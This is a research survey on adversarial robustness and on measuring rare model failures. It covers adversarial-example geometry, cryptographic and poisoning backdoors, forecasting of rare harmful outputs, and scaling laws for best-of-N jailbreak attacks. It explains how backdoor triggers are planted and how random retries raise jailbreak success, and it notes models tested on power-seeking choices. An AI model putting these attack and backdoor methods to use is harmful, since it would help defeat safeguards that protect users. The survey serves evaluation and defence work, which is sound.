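When some of a model's failures share a pattern, an attacker who knows the pattern can skip most of the search for an error. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 7 of 209 cleaned reading questions wrong, so a person trying such questions at random would need about 30 to see an error, while someone who knew about the "which happened second" pattern would usually need one.

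Most of these errors, however, are useless to an attacker. To exploit a cluster, an attacker has to be able to move an input into it and gain from the particular mistake that follows. It is hard to gain anything when a model labels a chameleon as a green lizard. A bus company that knew about the rounding error could sell one bus too many in 738, but only if it could also arrange for the right number of pupils.

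Of the clusters described here, conflicting instructions come closest to meeting both conditions. An attacker can add them to almost any text a model will read and can use them to request a particular result. But Golsefid measured only whether the models' answers were still right, and did not report how often a model gave the answer requested in the added text.

A lack of known error clusters offers little protection against attackers. An auditor has to show that a whole group of inputs has a raised error rate, using a limited sample and an imperfect answer key, while an attacker needs only one input that works and can often see directly whether an input worked. Vendrow and colleagues found their patterns by noticing one odd mistake and writing variations on it, and an attacker can do the same without any statistics.

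A successful jailbreak gives attackers the help they wanted, so jailbreaks may attract them even though most ordinary errors are of little value to them.

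## Does a very low error rate put the nearest error out of an attacker's reach?

An attacker who wants a mistake on one particular input can keep changing that input until the model gets it wrong. For images, this seems to become only slightly harder as errors become rarer, because even a huge fall in the error rate moves the nearest error only a little further away. The argument applies only partly to text, because there is no agreed way to measure how far an input is from an error.

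Most of the evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. For example, an altered photograph can look the same to a person while an image classifier gives it a completely different label.

### The distance to a flat boundary

A digital image is a list of numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The error set is a region of this space, and the attacker wants to find the nearest point in it to an image that the model gets right.

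Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate the length of that route to how often the model fails when the changes are random. They add Gaussian noise to an image, which means shifting each number by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model gets some fraction μ of these noisy copies wrong. If the error set has a flat boundary and fills everything on the far side of it (a "half-space"), the distance d to the nearest error follows in four steps:

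1. The shortest route from the clean image to the boundary meets it at a right angle.
2. A noisy copy is an error only if the noise moves the image by more than d in that one direction. Movement in the other directions makes no difference.
3. The noise in any single direction is itself normal with standard deviation σ. So μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.
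4. Solving for d gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is positive whenever μ is below one half.

Here are the distances for noise with σ = 0.1. The last column shows how much each of the 3,072 numbers would change if the attacker's change were spread evenly over them, in steps of the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Share of noisy copies that are errors | Distance to the nearest error | Average change per number |
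|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.1 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.4 steps |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 2.2 steps |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 2.8 steps |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million reduces errors ten-thousandfold but only doubles the distance to the nearest error. The normal distribution has very thin tails, so a small increase in distance greatly reduces the probability of an error.

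The noise is far longer than any of these distances. Its typical length is σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. But this length is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so the noise typically moves the image only about 0.1 along the direction of the nearest error. An attacker who knows that direction can put the whole change into it. When μ is 1%, the attacker can then reach an error with a change less than a twentieth as long as the noise. In three dimensions the attacker would not have this advantage, because the typical length of the noise would be only 0.17.

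The μ in the formula also differs from the error rate that a benchmark reports, because it is the error rate on noisy copies of one image. It can be much higher than a model's error rate on clean images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified only 77.5% of test images with the same noise correctly, while an ordinary model gets about 95% of clean images right.

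### What the inequality guarantees

Real error sets are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers every shape. If the noise lands in the error set with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides are equal for a half-space, so a flat boundary is the best case for the defender. No other shape with the same error rate can put errors further from the median noisy copy.

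The inequality limits how far away the errors can be, but doesn't set a minimum distance. A low μ is necessary for errors to be far from noisy images, but it isn't enough. A tiny region of errors right next to an image would hardly change μ, and an attacker could still use it.

The guarantee also applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean original. A model could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. With σ = 0.1, it would get about 1% of noisy copies wrong. The clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, not 0.23, even though a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.17 from one. Only experiments can show whether real models are more like this one or the half-space.

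### Measurements on image models

Ford and colleagues found that the error regions of image models look more like the half-space. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were errors. They then searched for the nearest error, using the model's internal calculations to work out which pixel changes would most increase its error. In models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the distance they measured was close to the formula's prediction for most images. Since a search can miss the nearest error, the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

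In one ImageNet example, a model mislabelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle" when the noise had a typical length of about 31. The formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

They also measured the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error for five models. These distances were already close to the maximum that the inequality allows, so the nearest errors could not have been much further away unless the models made fewer errors in noise. On ImageNet, changes smaller than 5 are almost invisible. For the nearest error to be more than 5 away, the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵, even with heavy noise of σ = 0.6.

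The model that departed most from the line had gone through adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images. Its nearest errors were further from clean images than the formula predicted. This doesn't break the inequality, which doesn't cover clean images. For noisy images, the model stayed within the limit, and most of its improvement came from making fewer errors on them.

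A model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was a clearer exception. After adversarial training it resisted small changes to each pixel, but it got only 78.2% of digits right in Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary model. It seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which cancels small changes. So the link between accuracy in noise and distance to the nearest error is strong in these models but not guaranteed, and a developer can improve one without the other.

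### Useful but fragile features

The formula doesn't explain why the boundary runs so close to ordinary images in the first place. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, models learn patterns that really do predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. A "feature" here is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, the definitions are:

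- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class.
- A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image.

Features that are useful but not robust are mostly invisible to people. To test whether they exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary model assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the results look like normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

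They trained new models on this collection and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. If the changes had been meaningless, the models should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. They scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training. In another version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label. A model that relied on what people can see would have got almost every test image wrong, but the models still scored 43.7%.

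If this account is right, the errors near an image are systematic, and a better average score does not show that they are going away. The fragile features help keep the error rate low on ordinary images, so training that rewards only accuracy encourages the model to use them, even though an attacker can manipulate them.

The account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that don't use such features, and that a new model can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Neither objection affects the half-space formula, which applies regardless of why the boundary is where it is.

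### Ordinary errors and adversarial errors are in different places

An attack on a photograph might produce an image that no camera would ever take, but this is very hard to check. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided the problem by using computer-drawn curves. The model had to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of parameters, so the researchers always knew the right answer and could measure how far the parameters were from the point where that answer changes.

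A network trained on 66 million such images classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, such as curves with a barely visible crossing. Of the misclassified images, 53% were within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images.

They then attacked the network by changing the parameters, so that every result was still a curve the program could draw, and accuracy fell only to 94.8%. When they instead changed the pixels directly, by an amount that is very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%. Almost any image was vulnerable to the pixel attack, including ones that are easy for a person to classify, and the errors did not cluster near the true boundary.

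Researchers use the term "data manifold" for the set of images that the program can draw, and they call errors on those images "on-manifold" and errors on any other images "off-manifold". An ordinary test samples only the manifold, so its error rate is very little help in predicting off-manifold errors. This was clearer with images twice as wide and tall. Test accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the strongest attack on the program's parameters only lowered it to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to changes in the pixels.

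Training on noisy images, which in effect makes the manifold thicker, raised accuracy under the small pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The remaining errors were again mostly on hard cases. This is encouraging, but the training required an enormous amount of perfectly labelled data, and similar training by Ford and colleagues helped much less on real photographs. On the larger images, the same defence gave 88.52% accuracy against an attack of equal strength per pixel. Kindermans and Staats don't expect it to scale indefinitely.

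### More pixels, smaller changes

More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of image size on real pictures in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank three collections of images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each on one size. For the most robust network at each size, they measured how large a change an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of the images that the network normally got right. From the smallest size to the largest, the average squared change needed per number in the image fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

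The largest images contain 39 times as many numbers as the smallest, so these figures imply that the total distance grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. Random noise that looks equally grainy at both sizes would be 6.25 times as long in the largest images. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore grew, as the half-space picture suggests. The networks for larger images were usually more accurate on unaltered images, so the attacks became less visible even as ordinary accuracy improved.

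Forcing one particular wrong answer was not much harder than causing an error of any kind. At the largest size, it took about 1.5 to 2 times the distance.

Several theorems predict that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class of images is spread fairly smoothly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny fraction of the space, and that this fraction shrinks as the images get larger. The theorems therefore give no useful prediction for real images, and robust classifiers may be possible in principle. It is still unclear whether the vulnerability comes mainly from geometry, the data or the way neural networks work.

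Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute the closeness of errors to the networks themselves. They sampled images that a network confidently assigned to a class, such as "cat", and measured how many dimensions the samples varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. This network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none under attack.

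The sampling started from random noise, which already varies in every direction, so the starting points may account for some of the 3,060 dimensions. The comparison of 18 networks is better evidence. Networks whose class regions had fewer dimensions were more robust, but even the most robust network's regions had far more dimensions than natural images do.

### How much of this applies to text

The half-space formula doesn't apply directly to text because it needs inputs that can change by any small amount, and words can't. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the geometry might hold there, but an attacker who can only type is limited to the lists that correspond to actual tokens.

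Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a similar result for inputs that consist of n separate pieces, where the distance between two inputs is the number of pieces that differ (the Hamming distance). If chance determines each piece independently, and errors aren't too rare, most inputs are within roughly √n changes of an error. A standard inequality makes this more exact. At least half of all inputs are within

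√(n/2) × (√ln(1/μ) + √ln 2)

changes of an error, where μ is the error rate. For an input of 10,000 words, this gives 245 changes if the error rate is one in a thousand and 322 if it is one in a million. As with images, a vast improvement in reliability buys little distance. Under the same assumptions, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) showed that an attacker can also find such errors in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input's length.

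But words in real text depend heavily on one another, and 10,000 independent words would be gibberish. Natural text may occupy only a small part of the space of possible word sequences, much as natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), which extends these attacks, says they don't rule out robust classifiers for specific kinds of input, such as images or voice. The same caution seems right for text.

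The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good translation changes almost every word and keeps the meaning. Someone writing a jailbreak usually doesn't have to stay close to any original text, because any wording that gets the forbidden answer will do. The effort needed to find an input that works therefore matters more to that attacker than its distance from a normal one.

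*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a theoretical model of how language models behave, with no notion of distance, to prove that if a behaviour has any chance of occurring, some prompt can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it would then leave such prompts in place. The existence of jailbreaks is consistent with this result, but the proof depends on the theoretical model's assumptions, and such a prompt may still be very hard to find.

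### Triggers that somebody planted

A model can also have a trigger that ordinary inputs would practically never hit but that works every time for someone who knows it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a dishonest developer could build one into any classifier. A backdoor of this kind relies on digital signatures, a cryptographic tool in which one person holds a secret key for signing messages and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The developer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier:

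1. The check treats one part of every input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is not valid, the classifier answers as usual.
3. If it is valid, the check takes over and gives whatever answer the developer chose.

Someone with the secret key can trigger the backdoor by slightly changing any input. Without the key, no practical amount of testing will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying a valid signature, a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding such an input.

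This is an extreme version of Model B from the start of this report. Its bad inputs are so rare that measuring the error rate could not reveal them, but each one causes a failure every time. A model with a negligible natural error rate can therefore still have a reliable trigger. This doesn't mean honestly trained models contain anything similar, since these backdoors need a malicious developer. Ordinary adversarial examples also differ in that anyone can search for them without a secret key.

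Inspecting the model's internals would probably expose a simple signature check. But for some small networks, Goldwasser and colleagues designed a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The developer plants it by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. An attacker triggers it by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the pattern and reuse it.

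Averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input can block a backdoor without finding it, if the trigger is small compared with the noise. But more noise causes more ordinary mistakes, and a developer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that is triggered by a larger change to the input.

Backdoors are easier to uncover if the attacker can only tamper with the labels of some training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that any training procedure that teaches a model to recognise a trigger from such labels can also teach a defender's model to recognise it. The defender needs full access to the original model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the triggers that the model could learn. When a trigger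 was based on a hard cryptographic problem, the model could not learn it and the defender could not reconstruct it. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but ordinary use of a model with a negligible natural error rate would hardly ever supply them.

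## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be predicted?

Failures too rare to appear in testing can sometimes be predicted. Even if a model passed every test, a developer can often estimate how close it will come to failing on the riskiest requests it receives. These estimates are rough and only work if future requests come from the same mix as the test requests.

Testing misses rare failures mainly because it covers far fewer prompts than deployment does. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

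### What a test without failures can reveal

One answer to a request only shows whether the model failed that time. Jones and colleagues instead measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour:

p(x) = P(B(o) = 1)

Here x is the request (or "query"), o is an answer sampled from the model, and B(o) is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

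Suppose one model has an elicitation probability below one in a billion on each of 1,000 test queries, and a second model has equally low probabilities on 990 of them but 1% on the other ten. If each query is asked once, the second model still has a 90% chance of passing the whole test. Both models would then have the same test result, but their elicitation probabilities would show that the second is much more likely to fail.

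Measuring these probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, because it already computes a probability for every token. The calculation leaves out harmful answers in any other wording.

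### Three measures of risk in deployment

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three kinds of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 0.5. It counts queries that cause the failure routinely.
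- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if each query is sent once, or 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

The riskiest queries largely determine all three, so the task is to predict how high the top elicitation probabilities will go as n grows.

### Extending a straight line

The forecast takes four steps, using natural logarithms:

1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). This spreads out probabilities that would otherwise be squeezed together near 0 or 1. A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
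2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth for about one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to those ten points.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

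Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, provides the reason to expect a straight line. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which log S is almost straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee this, so confidence in the method depends on how well it works in practice.

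A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is 0.6:

| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.00001 | measured |
| One in 1,000 | 0.001 | measured |
| One in 10,000 | 0.016 | forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 0.083 | forecast |
| One in a million | 0.22 | forecast |

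For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast worst-query risk is about 8%, but the aggregate risk is about 55% because many small risks add up. Only about one in 30 million queries fails more than half the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model write 100,000 queries on each. They tested the now-old models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with the base versions of both. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with the results on much larger samples.

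Forecasts based on 900 queries predicted the risk of the worst query among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

They compared this with a simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The log-normal estimates had an average error of a factor of about 250. They also underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

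The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of at least 2,000. A small error in the predicted height of the tail produces a large error in the predicted number of queries above a threshold.

Most of these tests concerned the tiny probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a more realistic check, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the term.

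The method also worked when no one was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking more power. Forecasts of the highest probability that Claude would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. However, a model's quiz answers may not be a good guide to what it would do as an agent.

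### How concentrated the risk is

When the line fits, a small share of queries accounts for most of the risk. In the made-up example, the 100 riskiest of the 100,000 queries would cause about 85% of the expected failures. This is closer to Model C, which fails some of the time on a few bad inputs, than to Model A, which is equally likely to fail on any input. But chance still matters, since even the riskiest query in the example usually gets a safe answer. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query fails often.

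Ordinary mistakes can be even more concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned school maths problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. It tested three small models, including gpt-oss-20b, and took a majority vote over repeated answers to filter out random errors. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In a typical failure, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Single values also accounted for 86% of another model's failures on one template and 81% of the third model's failures on another.

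These are among the clearest cases. Failures were much more spread out in some other templates, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to analyse. Even so, the results show that a model can be over 99.9% accurate on a type of problem and still have a simple, repeatable weakness.

The concentration also reduces the number of runs needed to measure rare failures. Plain random sampling takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. Kim and colleagues began with random versions, shifted towards the values that appeared in failures, and then corrected the estimate for the shift. In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision.

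A forecast of worst-query risk gives a number but doesn't identify the dangerous queries or what they have in common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats measuring the risk and finding the failures as separate tasks, which it calls "estimation" and "exploration". Developers need estimation to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They need exploration to fix its failures, and attackers need it to exploit them.

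### A harder test on real prompts

The straight-line forecast was less accurate when Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real user prompts. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, whose creators had marked them as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

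They identify three reasons why a forecast can miss:

- **Noise.** Ten scores are a small sample, and a slightly different set of queries would give a different line. With the usual way of estimating S, this tends to make forecasts too high.
- **Curvature.** The true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. On a different measure, a toxicity rating, the forecast was too high, apparently because the scores were approaching a ceiling.
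- **Missing kinds of query.** If deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test doesn't, the line describes only the other kinds and can be far too low.

Rare failures can't be predicted from ordinary prompts if those prompts hold no information about them. One experiment built around this problem used a small model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts came from an automated search for ones that would make the model reveal the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

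Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead, training it so that its scores on common prompts would better predict its worst scores. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment, and a gentler version reduced it about threefold on the WildChat prompts. They warn that such training might lower a model's scores without making it safer, for instance if the model reveals the password later in its reply.

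### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Another approach specifies a failure exactly and estimates its probability without extrapolating from the riskiest queries. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. They generated random inputs according to fixed rules and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. The models always picked their most probable token, so each input either always produced that particular token or never did, as in Model B. The probability therefore measures the size of the error set.

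The events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, which is usually too few to see even one such event. To find the true values, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs. They compared two main approaches:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that cause the event and then corrects for having searched. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely to come up than it would be by chance, an event on that input counts as only a thousandth.
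- **Activation extrapolation** looks at the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. One version splits them into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pair. From 65,536 real runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible even when the event's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton's example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a fixed-length code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability.

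These experiments used tiny models with one to four layers, random strings of tokens and single-token outputs, which is very different from estimating how often a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. Angell, Singhal and colleagues came closer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) by applying importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more willing to comply, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected the estimate for the change. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

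This supplies the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues mostly had to approximate with fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues used them to predict worst-case risk on unseen queries, and the predictions were close. However, the task was fairly easy. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and split them at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both the test and deployment sets.

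The estimated risk for one wording of a request was also a poor guide to the risk for another. For Phi-4, a small open model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to one request was about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings of that request, it was 19%, although the rewordings were not designed as attacks.

### When the mix of queries changes

All these estimates depend on the mix of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts generated by a formula. Changing the formula changed the probabilities substantially. They therefore recommend using the results to compare models, not to predict how often such answers would occur in real use.

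A developer can get closer to the real mix of user requests by replaying old conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a system that does this. Its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real tools, not from changes in what users asked.

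The system can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Jones and colleagues' method could in principle extend the results to rarer behaviours, but the errors on WildChat are a reason for caution.

Even a small change in the mix of queries can make a forecast badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A developer who knows that high-risk queries will be at most 1,000 times more common in deployment than in testing can compensate by forecasting for a deployment 1,000 times larger.

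An adaptive attacker may not stay within any such limit. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who kept drawing queries from the same source, regardless of how the model answered. Someone who learns from each refusal will move towards queries that work, including kinds the test would never have produced.

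## How fast does the chance of success grow when an attacker keeps retrying?

An attacker who keeps retrying usually makes progress quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The model complies within a few attempts with the requests it is worst at refusing, but it can refuse others thousands of times. How sharply progress slows depends on how unevenly failures are spread over requests, so the growth curve is evidence about how random or systematic those failures are.

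### Ten thousand versions of the same request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) named this kind of attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and measured how its success rate grows with more attempts. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker tries N random variations or samples and succeeds if any one works. They took 159 harmful requests, randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each to models that are now old. The attack is static because the model's answers don't influence the next version of the request.

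Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. When the attack retried each request with random changes, the model complied with 41% of them within 100 attempts each and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000 attempts. Making 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 in total and succeeded for about half of the requests.

This growth is slow compared with what equal odds would produce. If every request had been equally weak, 41% after 100 attempts would have become 99.5% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results much better:

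−log(ASR@N) = a × N^−b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the predictions were too low for the models with the highest final ASR.

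### Why many fast curves add up to a slow one

The power law is surprising because no single request should follow one. If each attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This exponential decay is eventually much faster than any power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the difference. Each request does follow its own exponential curve, but the average over requests of very different difficulty can still follow a power law. The argument has three steps:

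1. After N attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the requests whose p is well above 1/N, and has probably not broken those whose p is well below it.
2. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N.
3. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^α, the unbroken share is proportional to (1/N)^α, which is N^−α.

Suppose half of the requests have a p below one in 10, a quarter below one in 100, an eighth below one in 1,000, and so on. About half of them will then be unbroken after 10 attempts, a quarter after 100 and an eighth after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share still unbroken, so α is about 0.3.

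This explanation only works if there is a long tail of increasingly hard requests in the right proportions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports such a tail in the results of Best-of-N attacks on several leading models. The results for Llama 3 8B had no such tail, and its overall attack success rate didn't follow a power law either, which is good evidence for the explanation.

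### The same average with three different curves

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this argument into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero, it has exactly the kind of tail that the third step requires. For large N, this gives

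share unbroken ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^−α

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction doesn't depend on N, so α alone sets how fast the unbroken share falls.

The table compares three hypothetical models that all have a mean success rate of 0.1% per attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 0.1% chance | Chances follow Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.1% of requests always fail, the rest never |
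|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

The outer columns are Models A and B from the start of this report. Under the Beta distribution, attempts succeed more than 1% of the time for about one request in 40, but less than about six times in a million for half of the requests. An attacker would need about 2.2 million attempts per request to succeed on 63% of them, compared with 1,000 if all requests were equally weak.

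### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

SABER makes its forecast as follows:

1. Attack each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Start from the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α to predict the share after N.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 requests, with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000. Across the 12 combinations, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average to 1.66. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

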